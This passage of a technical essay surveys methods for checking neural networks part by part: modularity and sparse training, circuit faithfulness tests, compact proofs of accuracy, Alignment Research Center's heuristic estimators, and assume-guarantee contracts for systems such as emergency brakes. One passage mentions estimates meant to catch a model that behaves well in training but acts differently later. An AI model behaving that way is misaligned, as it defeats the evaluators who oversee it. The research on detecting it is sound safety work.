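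Lepori and colleagues describe an earlier study that used masks, by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in which a network trained on both addition and multiplication used different subnetworks for the two. However, subnetworks that solved one portion of a dataset built from recombined elements often failed on another portion. This suggests that the networks didn't reuse the same parts in every context. An evaluator who approved the part that performs an operation in one context might therefore have to find and check another part that performs it elsewhere.

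### Separable weights, shared work

Researchers can also measure modularity from the weights alone. They treat neurons as points and weights as links of different strengths, then divide the neurons into groups so that the total strength of the links between groups is as low as possible. Random weights can divide quite well by chance, so researchers compare the result with copies of the network with shuffled weights.

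*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) measured how separable small image classifiers were after pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. The pruned networks were often more separable than all 320 shuffled copies, but trained networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a network with more separable weights also divides its work into more separate parts. Zhang used DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Pruning 70% of its weights raised a measure of modularity from 0.27 to 0.54, and pruning 90% raised it to 1.03. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang looked for a small circuit that could reproduce the model's decisions about that kind. These circuits contained 15% of all nodes on average in the original model. In the pruned models, they were slightly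 larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, and overlapped at least as much.

In the original model, 2.66% of the nodes belonged to at least 90% of the circuits, about 14 times as many as expected by chance. A fault in these nodes could affect decisions about almost any kind of object, so evaluators who were each assigned one kind of object would not be checking independent parts.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) studied networks that were built with modules. Networks with moderately high structural modularity could have almost no specialisation. Only very sparse connections between the modules ensured specialisation. A likely reason is that a few connections can carry a lot of information, so the number of connections is a poor measure of how much one module depends on another.

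### Training with few connections or few active neurons

Ordinary training separates functions only partly, so some researchers train networks to be more separable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

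The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other node at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models with the same prediction error. One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies its type, and an attention head carries that information to where the closing mark belongs. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections in all, so an evaluator could inspect every route by which the rest of the network affects them.

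Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

Researchers have also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. So far they have tried this on small models with four layers.

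Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons instead. Their main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their output. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o mini describe a neuron from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict which other texts would. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. However, the sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one. In the widest version, with 16,384 neurons per layer and only eight active at a time, 23% of the neurons were almost never used.

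Such a model is also useful for testing methods for finding parts in ordinary networks, because its real units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse dictionary on one of its MLPs, then compared the patterns they learned with what the neurons actually write. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the dictionary, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither method fully recovered the true parts, even with the right number of units and the right number active.

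### Penalties and competition between modules

A trainer can also fix the groups of neurons in advance and penalise connections between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reported that methods for promoting separable weights reduced accuracy only slightly in small, fully connected networks. A variant gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections more than short ones. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended this variant to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act through trial and error.

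Penalties have worked less well on harder image tasks. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, conclude that penalising connections between groups lowers accuracy without giving the groups meaningful roles. Zhang cites a study in which networks trained this way had smaller circuits for each kind of object, but the groups were no more specialised than before.

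Rossigneux and Haroun divide a layer into 4, 8 or 16 competing groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest response passes its output on. Training encourages a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the groups over many images, but it does not specify which images belong to which group. On images of 100 kinds of object, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Kinds from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as chance would predict. The network was small, with about 1.6 million weights in its fully connected layers.

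### Weights that can be read directly

A different approach is to change the network's arithmetic so that researchers can work out what a layer does without running it. In an ordinary layer, a neuron may replace negative values with zero, so its effect depends on which inputs happen to make it negative. A bilinear layer avoids this by multiplying two weighted sums. If the sums are *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, then

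(*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*) = *x*² − *y*²

for every possible input. The result has no term containing both *x* and *y*, which proves that the two inputs don't interact in this layer. An ablation test could only have shown this for the inputs tried.

Deeper networks are harder to analyse this way because each further layer of this kind doubles the highest power in the formula. After ten layers, the formula can contain terms of degree 1,024 and is far too long to write out, so researchers need ways to analyse the layers without multiplying everything out. The research group CompInterp (2025) is developing such methods for its *χ*-nets, which combine neural networks with tensors (tables of numbers in several dimensions). The group aims to provide mathematical guarantees about subcircuits with no loss of performance, but in April 2025 it was still working on extending the methods to transformers.

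### Whether a module does what its label suggests

A module's label can be wrong even when the trainer designed the module. A trainer might label a module "dogs" because pictures of dogs activate it, while later layers also use its output as information about the background. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes in the sparse models still take part in several tasks, and that some convey information through how strongly they are active, not only whether they are active.

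One way to test whether a module is independent is to run it without the others. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a control network with the same incentives to specialise, but left all its groups switched on during training. Its groups also came to respond to different categories, yet they had learned to rely on one another and did not work properly when used one at a time. The labels, which described when each group was active, therefore did not describe what it could do alone.

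Circuits need a similar test, because a circuit may behave differently without the rest of the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and largely confirmed that they have smaller circuits than dense ones. But the search could also find small circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. In one nonsensical task, the correct next word was "is" if a sentence began with a man's name and "when" if it began with a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

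Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. At the point where the model had to choose between "him" and "her", a node in one circuit signalled the gender of the first person mentioned, but in the full model the same node's activation didn't depend on that person. Many circuits for this task failed whenever both people in the sentence had the same gender, although the full model chose correctly in 81% of such cases.

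Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Most of these experiments set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Still, the sixteenfold reduction was measured on circuits found by this kind of search, so the comparison needs repeating with a stricter test. Gao and colleagues think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

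Researchers tested one circuit from a sparse model by using it to predict the full model's mistakes. The circuit estimates how deeply a list in code is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

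*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested labels for single weights on a broad sample of text instead of one task. A language model wrote a short program to predict where in a text each weight would matter. On text the language model had not seen, the researchers then removed the weight everywhere except at the predicted places. A label passed if keeping the weight only at those places reliably prevented at least 75% of the damage from removing it completely, and if keeping it only at the other places prevented at most 25%. The program also had to pick out at most half of all places, since otherwise a program that picked every place would pass.

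In a sparse model trained on stories, 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights had a label that passed the test, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. The figure was 15% for one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had a label that passed. Sparse training therefore makes labels much more dependable, but most of the nonzero weights in a sparse model still have no short description that passes the test.

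## From explained parts to a guarantee about the network

A label that passes a test on sampled text can still fail on other text. A proof covering every input would rule this out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network's parts to prove lower limits on its accuracy. The network was small enough to test on every input, so they could compare these limits with its actual accuracy.

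### A network that finds the largest number

The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which on average answered 99.92% of inputs correctly.

The network's calculation divides exactly into three paths:

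- The QK circuit determines how much attention the head pays to each of the four numbers. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest usually gets most of the attention.
- The OV circuit turns the numbers the head attends to into scores for the 64 possible answers. For every number above about 6, the highest score goes to the number itself, so this circuit copies.
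- The direct path carries the last of the four numbers past the head to the output. It has little effect on the scores.

On the input 50, 49, 12, 7, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 should get the highest score.

Everything that affects the output travels along these paths, so the coverage condition holds by construction.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

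Each proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem is that a certain program, given the weights of any network with this design, never returns a number above the network's true accuracy. The calculation is a record of running that program on one network. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it.

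The explanation helps researchers design a faster program, but the theorem doesn't assume that the explanation is true. If the explanation is wrong, the program returns a low number, perhaps zero, but never one that is too high. An evaluator can therefore use an explanation from someone she doesn't trust.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each copy. The table gives averages for five of them.

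| Strategy | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Check each of the three paths exhaustively | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Rely further on the explanation of each path | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| The same, without sharing averages between parts | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Also simplify the QK circuit and direct path as far as possible | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

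The second strategy works because a head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. Roughly, a mixture of several smaller numbers can't push the network's output further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. To certify the input 50, 30, 12, 7, the program only needs to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as 50, 30, 30, 7 and 50, 12, 12, 7. It also assumes the least favourable order. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, but the program can no longer certify some inputs that the network gets right. About 790,000 inputs remain uncertified, although the network fails on only about 13,000. That may be acceptable for a claim about average accuracy, but a claim that the network never makes a certain mistake would need a bound of 100%.

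The third strategy uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. The program groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the head copies each as badly as it copies the worst in the group. It also calculates the most harm the direct path could do and assumes that much harm on every input.

To measure how much each strategy leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour. Running every input leaves 2³⁰ values (about a billion), one score for each possible answer to each input. Checking the paths separately leaves about 16,000, and the third strategy about 8,000. Proofs that use more of the explanation are shorter but generally prove a lower accuracy. Among proofs of the same kind, however, the accuracy proved is higher for networks that fit the explanation more closely, so it is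 partly a measure of how faithful the explanation is.

Checking the paths separately saves more computation as the input grows. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. Checking the paths separately took under two minutes and proved an accuracy of at least 88.4% on average. Sampling had given a more exact figure of 99.5%, but without the certainty of a proof.

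### Worst cases that cannot happen together

The fourth strategy does much worse than the third because it adds up worst cases that never occur on the same input. Suppose that when the last number is high, path A adds 10 to the right answer's lead and path B subtracts 10, and that when it is low, neither path changes the lead. The two effects always cancel. But A's evaluator reports a worst case of 0, which occurs when the last number is low, and B's evaluator reports a worst case of −10, which occurs when it is high. Adding these worst cases guarantees only that the two paths together shrink the lead by no more than 10.

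A's evaluator can fix this by passing on A's average contribution for each value of the last number. B's evaluator adds this to B's contribution and finds that the total is 0 in both cases. A's evaluator then only has to report how far A departs from its averages. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick, and it raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9% to 70.2%. As with the single thermometer in Simon's second room, an evaluator needed only a short summary of the other part, but someone first had to understand both parts well enough to choose that summary.

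### Compounding structureless errors

Researchers' explanation of a part usually leaves a residue they don't understand. In an ordinary ablation, they might replace this residue with its average, but in a proof they have to assume it takes whatever values would hurt the network's accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this a **pessimal ablation**. The adversary in VPD is similar, but it only searches for a bad case, while a proof must cover the worst one.

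The residue causes the most trouble when it passes through several parts. The QK circuit is a product of four matrices, in which the strongest pattern, giving larger numbers more attention, is about 600 times as strong as the next. The researchers removed the leading patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like random noise. The table shows how much this noise could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores in the copy they studied most closely.

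| How to limit the effect of the noise | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look at the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use only the most the product can stretch any input | 10.7 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch an input, then multiply the four figures | 43 |
| Use the best method found whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of parameters | 97 |
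| Use the overall size of the entries in each matrix, then multiply the four figures | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 7, so the true effect of 1.85 is harmless. A proof that allows for an effect of 43 cannot rule out that the noise outweighs a difference of six between two numbers. A proof that allows for 2,732 cannot rule out that the network attends to 0 instead of 63, so it proves nothing.

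The separate figures give such a poor limit because each matrix stretches some inputs much more than others. Multiplying the figures assumes that the input the first matrix stretches most comes out in the form that the second stretches most, and so on. In this network, this mostly doesn't happen. But nobody knows a short argument for why, and multiplying the matrices to confirm it requires the computation that the shorter proof was meant to save. With the limit of 97, the accuracy the researchers could prove for this copy fell from 64% to 29%.

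They call such residues compounding structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle to short proofs. They suspect that many networks may have no short, understandable explanation of why errors don't build up.

### How errors grow along a chain

A general limit applies to any chain of parts. Let *fᵢ* be the function that part *i* computes, and let *gᵢ* be the working version someone rebuilds from the part's explanation. Suppose *gᵢ* never differs from *fᵢ* by more than *εᵢ*, and *fᵢ* never enlarges a difference between two inputs by more than a factor of *Lᵢ*, called its amplification.

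Let *eᵢ* be the gap between the network and the chain of explanations after *i* parts. When part *i* runs, its inputs already differ by up to *eᵢ*₋₁. The part can multiply that difference by *Lᵢ*, and its own explanation can add another *εᵢ*, so

*eᵢ* ≤ *Lᵢeᵢ*₋₁ + *εᵢ*

Both chains start from the same input, so *e*₀ = 0. Applying the rule *n* times gives

*e*ₙ ≤ *ε*₁*L*₂*L*₃…*L*ₙ + *ε*₂*L*₃…*L*ₙ + … + *ε*ₙ

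The total error is at most the sum of each part's error times the amplification of all later parts. The table shows this bound for 12 parts whose explanations are each off by at most 0.01.

| Amplification of each part | Limit on the total error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | about 41 |

With an amplification of 2, the first part's error of 0.01 can grow to 20.48 by the end, which is half the total error. To keep the total below 1, every explanation would have to be accurate to within 0.00024.

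Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing each component's mechanism "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This still holds in the limit when the reconstructions are approximate. If the network amplifies errors by a finite amount, small enough errors in each part will give any desired accuracy in the final output. But how small they must be depends on every later part, so an evaluator who studies one part can't tell whether its reconstruction is close enough. The error allowed may also be so small that the only adequate explanation is a copy of the weights.

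The derivation also requires each explanation to be accurate on the inputs it receives from the explanations before it, which may differ from any that the network produces. An evaluator who checks explanations only on the network's own activations can still use a version of the limit, but it must use the amplification of the explanations instead of the amplification of the parts. A reconstruction that is accurate on normal activations but whose output changes sharply with small changes in its input would then give a very loose limit.

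In a real network, the error may be far smaller than this limit. If the 12 errors had random signs and an amplification of 1, their total would typically be about 0.035 instead of 0.12. But if each part doubled every difference, random signs would help much less, and the typical total would still be about 24.

### Proofs for other small tasks

An error in the network's final scores matters only if it is large enough to change the answer. If the right answer leads every other answer by 1 point, an error of 0.12 in each score can't change the result. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, based their proofs on this lead. They trained 100 networks, each with a single hidden layer, to take two reorderings of five objects and find the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120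 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. According to the explanation, this network treats all pairs alike, so a single run shows how far the right answer's score is ahead on every pair. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones, and certifies a pair if the right answer's lead is larger than this distance.

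Two earlier teams had studied networks trained on such tasks and reached the incompatible accounts that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite as an example of the need for better criteria. According to one team, neurons respond identically to all members of certain families of reorderings. A proof based on that account gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues drew on observations from both teams for their own account, which gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The program based on their account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair.

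For about half of the networks, the researchers' explanation also gave a bound of 0%. They inspected these networks and found that many didn't fit the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the required combinations of neurons. Among the 55 networks without such visible faults, the average bound was 91.7%. So the failed proofs exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding.

Earlier tests that intervened on the networks' activations had not exposed such gaps. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which the account based on families could not be correct, the results still supported that account. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation but that a poor bound is only weak evidence against one. The rejected account does describe real features of the networks, and its bound of 0% may be partly due to needlessly pessimistic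 steps in turning it into a proof.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi also worked on the study of reorderings, so the endorsement is not independent.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network that adds on a clock with 59 hours, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that the network represents numbers as angles and that its MLP doubles an angle, but they had shown this only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues explained how the MLP does it. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, its neurons together approximate the integral

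∫ ReLU(cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)) cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

taken over a full circle of values of *φ*. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and *k* is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own value of *φ* and supplies one rectangle under the curve, and adding up the rectangles gives roughly the area.

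This account let the researchers bound the MLP's error without running it on every input. For the four values of *k* that the main network used, they proved that the approximation was off by at most 48 to 70% of the integral's typical size, while the actual error was only 3 to 5%. The rectangles count some area twice where they overlap and miss some where they leave gaps. Neighbouring errors partly cancel, but the researchers had no computationally efficient way to account for this. As before, the bound is loose because errors offset each other for reasons nobody can state briefly.

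Their more detailed analysis also showed that the original account was incomplete. That account predicted weak scores for certain pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the clock, but the network's scores for those pairs were strong. Yip and colleagues traced the strong scores to a smaller signal at twice the frequency in the same neurons, which helps in exactly these cases.

These proofs all concern one-layer networks and tasks for which a short rule gives the right answer to every input. There is no such rule for proving that a language model's summaries are honest. Scaling the method to larger networks also depends on whether researchers can explain those networks faithfully, which Gross and colleagues describe as an open question.

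### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid compounding errors by asking what typically happens instead of what happens in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their study, has been developing this idea since 2022, when Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* introduced the **heuristic estimator**. This hypothetical algorithm takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, then returns a best guess at the expression's value. It treats quantities as independent until an argument shows that they are related.

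For the chain of 12 parts with an amplification of 1, such an estimator might treat the signs of the errors as independent and estimate a typical total error of 0.035. It would raise the estimate to 0.12 if someone pointed out that all the errors have the same sign, whereas a proof has to allow for 0.12 from the start.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably 5 too low, it should already have added 5. The 2022 paper did not settle whether any estimator meets all the requirements it proposed, and the 2024 paper found barriers to building an accurate one for two estimation problems.

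The organisation has since concentrated on a more measurable goal, estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains why this matters for safety. If a model produces a catastrophic output on one input in a billion, a million random inputs will probably not reveal it. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, current and former researchers at the Alignment Research Center conjecture that a method that uses the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. They call this the matching sampling principle.

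*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for untrained networks, whose weights are random. For example, if a single neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. One formula gives this average exactly, whereas an estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

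For a whole network, the method summarizes how each layer's activations are distributed, calculating each summary from the previous layer's. The simplest summaries contain averages. More detailed ones add how pairs of neurons vary together, and then higher-order **cumulants**, which measure departures from a bell curve. The interface between layers is therefore a short description of many inputs at once. More detail makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer to compute.

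The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, their best method reaches a given small average error in time proportional to the network's width *n*, while sampling takes time proportional to *n*². They also conjecture that, for a given level of detail, the error grows only as a power of the number of layers. In the chain with an amplification of 2, by contrast, the limit roughly doubles with each additional part.

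In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. However, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that it often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Sampling gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in *N*, where *N* is the number of samples. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller to within 30%. The researchers also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, although this worked no better than ordinary training.

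The method doesn't yet work for trained networks. It assumes that activations are close to a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it, but training can make particular, more complicated departures important. Alignment Research Center suspects that an estimator will need "advice" about which ones to track, updated at each step of training. Even for a 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models, the organisation would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the organisation's contest to improve the method for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

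### Why an estimate is not a guarantee

A good estimate can still be wrong. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their method's error is small on average over randomly chosen weights. The proof doesn't limit the error for any particular network, and trained weights are far from random. If an estimate is based on two parts failing independently, but training has made them fail together, the estimated chance that both fail may be far too low.

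Sampling also leaves uncertainty, but its margin of error doesn't depend on how the network works. If a network passes three million independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in a million inputs of that kind. Heuristic estimates of trained networks have no comparable error bound. An evaluator might check the estimator against sampling on common events, but would have to assume that it remains accurate for events too rare to sample.

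The Alignment Research Center hopes that estimates could eventually detect a model that behaves well throughout training but would act differently later, and that developers could train models directly on such estimates. Training on an estimate would make its errors more dangerous, because it could favour networks whose risks the estimator underestimates. The organisation argues that these errors would differ greatly from those of ordinary training, which may never encounter a rare disaster.

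A proof avoids these problems only if its bound is useful. An engineer deciding which of two networks to improve would learn more from a fallible estimate than from a proof that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of every network. But an estimate cannot establish that a network never takes a forbidden action, because even a very low estimated probability leaves open the possibility that the network takes the action on some input.

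## Contracts for systems with learned components

In many products, a neural network is one of several components. A self-driving car may use a network to estimate the distance to the car ahead, ordinary software to decide when to brake, and machinery to do the braking. Engineers can work out what the rest of the system needs from the network, and check only that the network provides it.

The standard method for checking a system part by part is **assume-guarantee reasoning**. Engineers give each component a **contract**, which states what the component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. They check each component against its own contract. Then they prove that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions other components rely on, and that the guarantees together imply the property required of the whole system.

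The method works well for ordinary software. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) applied it to a NASA design with four computers that check one another. Proving the whole system's contract from the contracts of the four computers took 7 seconds on a laptop. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) used contracts in a partly automatic proof about a protocol from the database company MongoDB. Existing fully automatic methods of the same type could not handle that protocol.

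### How contracts fit together

Suppose a car must brake fully whenever the car ahead is 10 metres away or less. The contract for its perception system is that, in dry weather, the reported distance is within 0.1 metres of the true one. The contract for its controller is that it brakes fully whenever the reported distance is 10.1 metres or less. If the true distance is at most 10 metres in dry weather, the reported distance is at most 10.1 metres, so the car brakes fully. The people who check the two components don't need to study each other's work, but they have to agree on the 0.1-metre margin of error.

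A run of the system satisfies a contract with assumption *A* and guarantee *G* if *A* ⇒ *G*, meaning that *G* holds or *A* fails. In rain, the assumption fails, so the perception system satisfies its contract whatever distance it reports. A satisfied contract is useful only if somebody also checks that the assumption holds.

Engineers use two main operations on contracts:

- **Refinement** replaces a contract with a stronger one. A contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. A sensor that is accurate to 0.05 metres in all weather can replace the one above without any change to the rest of the proof.
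- **Composition** joins the contracts of connected components into one for the larger component they form. Together, the perception system and controller guarantee that in dry weather the car brakes fully at 10 metres or less.

### An emergency brake with three sensors

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that combines proofs, tests and assumptions about components into one result for the system. Its main example is a simulated car that must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. The simulated car has three distance sensors. The radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. The third is a camera that uses machine learning and has no such guarantee.

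A filter passes on the median of the three readings. The median of three numbers lies between any two of them, so if the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too. If the true distance is 20 metres and the sensors report 20.05, 19.93 and 34, the filter passes on 20.05.

| Component | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and laser | Accurate to 0.1 metres in their rated conditions | Assumed from manufacturers' guarantees |
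| Median filter | Passes on the middle reading | Proof |
| Perception system in all other conditions | Accurate to 0.1 metres | Tests in simulation |
| Speedometer | Reports the true speed | Assumed |
| Controller | Brakes fully if the reported distance is at most 0.1 metres above a danger threshold | Proof |
| Actuator | Full braking slows the car by a fixed amount at each time step until it stops | Assumed to hold in at least 99% of runs |

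Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They proved nothing about the software that normally sets the throttle, because a small safety filter overrides it when the car gets too close to the other car. They also proved that these contracts together keep the car at a safe distance, assuming limits on how fast both cars drive and change speed.

The radar's and laser's conditions both hold in 35% of the simulated situations. The tool counts these as passes without running them and tests only the other 65%.

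Writing the proofs by hand took significant time. For a second example of similar complexity, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Since Lean checks the proofs, an evaluator doesn't have to trust whoever wrote them.

### Combining the verdicts

If one contract holds in at least a fraction *p*₁ of runs and another in at least *p*₂, then by the union bound both hold in at least

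*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

of runs. After eight hours of testing, the tool established that the perception contract held in at least 95.59% of runs. Adding the actuator's 99% and subtracting 100% gives 94.59% for the whole car.

Each figure also has a confidence level, the chance that the procedure that produced it gives a bound no higher than the true fraction. Perception and the actuator each have a confidence level of 99.9%. If the evidence for the two is independent, the confidence that both bounds are correct is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%.

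| Example | With contracts | Baseline, same testing time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | at least 94.59% | at least 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Drone | at least 99.81% | at least 99.61% | 99.9% |

Vin and colleagues say that their baseline tests the whole system, and report that with contracts the brake needed only 15 minutes to beat the baseline's eight-hour result. But their detailed output shows that the brake's baseline tested only the perception contract, in all conditions, and then used the same proofs and the same 99% for the actuator as the contract method. The improvement from 91.55% to 94.59% therefore measures the value of the sensor guarantees, not of dividing up the car. Testing the whole car might have given a higher bound than either figure, because the perception tests counted a run as a failure whenever a reading was off by more than 0.1 metres, even if the car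 kept its distance.

The drone example compares contracts with whole-system tests. The drone flies along a wall and must stay more than 1 metre from both the wall and the floor, but it must move closer when it is too far away. Satellite positioning is accurate to 0.3 metres when reception is good, and a camera-based system is equally accurate in light wind. All the conditions for the drone's guarantees hold in 53% of situations.

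Neither analysis found any failures, so the bounds depend only on how many situations each counted. If the drone succeeds in a fraction *p* of situations, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*, and the bound is the value of *p* that makes this 0.1%. The baseline simulated 1,752 situations, which gives 99.61%. The analysis with contracts simulated 1,738 and also counted 1,980 covered by the proofs and assumptions. The total of 3,718 gives 99.81%, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about half the baseline's.

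### What the addition depends on

Adding the fractions is valid only if they refer to the same distribution of runs, so Vin and colleagues test a component inside a simulation of the whole system, where it receives the inputs that the system actually produces. A collection of photographs used to test perception might contain less rain than the car meets, and it wouldn't reflect how the car's braking changes the distances it measures next. The actuator's 99% doesn't meet this standard, because it stands in for tests that somebody would have to do elsewhere.

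The researchers also assume that the evidence for different contracts is independent. They need this assumption to multiply the confidence levels, but not to add the fractions. Using one batch of simulations to test two contracts could violate it, because an unlucky batch might make both bounds too high. In the brake example, dropping the assumption would barely lower the guaranteed confidence, which would still be at least 0.999 + 0.999 − 1, or 99.8%.

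Independent samples do not protect against a mistake that affects all of them, such as a simulator that makes rain too easy for every sensor. The brake example also contains no neural network. Its simulated camera reports the true distance plus a small random error, so the example shows how to combine evidence but not how well a real network would perform.

### Proving the network's contract

If a network is small and its inputs are a few meaningful numbers, a specialised solver can sometimes prove its contract for every allowed input. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, connected such solvers to proof assistants, the programs with which people write and check mathematical proofs. Their link is a specification language called Vehicle. For a network *N*, it divides the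 proof into two claims:

*ψ*(*N*) and, for every function *f*, *ψ*(*f*) ⇒ *Φ*(*W*(*S*(*f*)))

Here *ψ* is the network's contract, *Φ* is the whole-system property, *S* is the ordinary software, and *W* is a model of the physical world. The solver proves the first claim. The second claim applies to any function that satisfies the contract, so people prove it in the proof assistant without looking at the network's weights.

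One example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the network receives the current and previous readings of how far the car is from the middle of the road, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and each reading is off by at most 0.25. The contract is that if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then

|*N*(*x*₀, *x*₁) + 2*x*₀ − *x*₁| < 1.25

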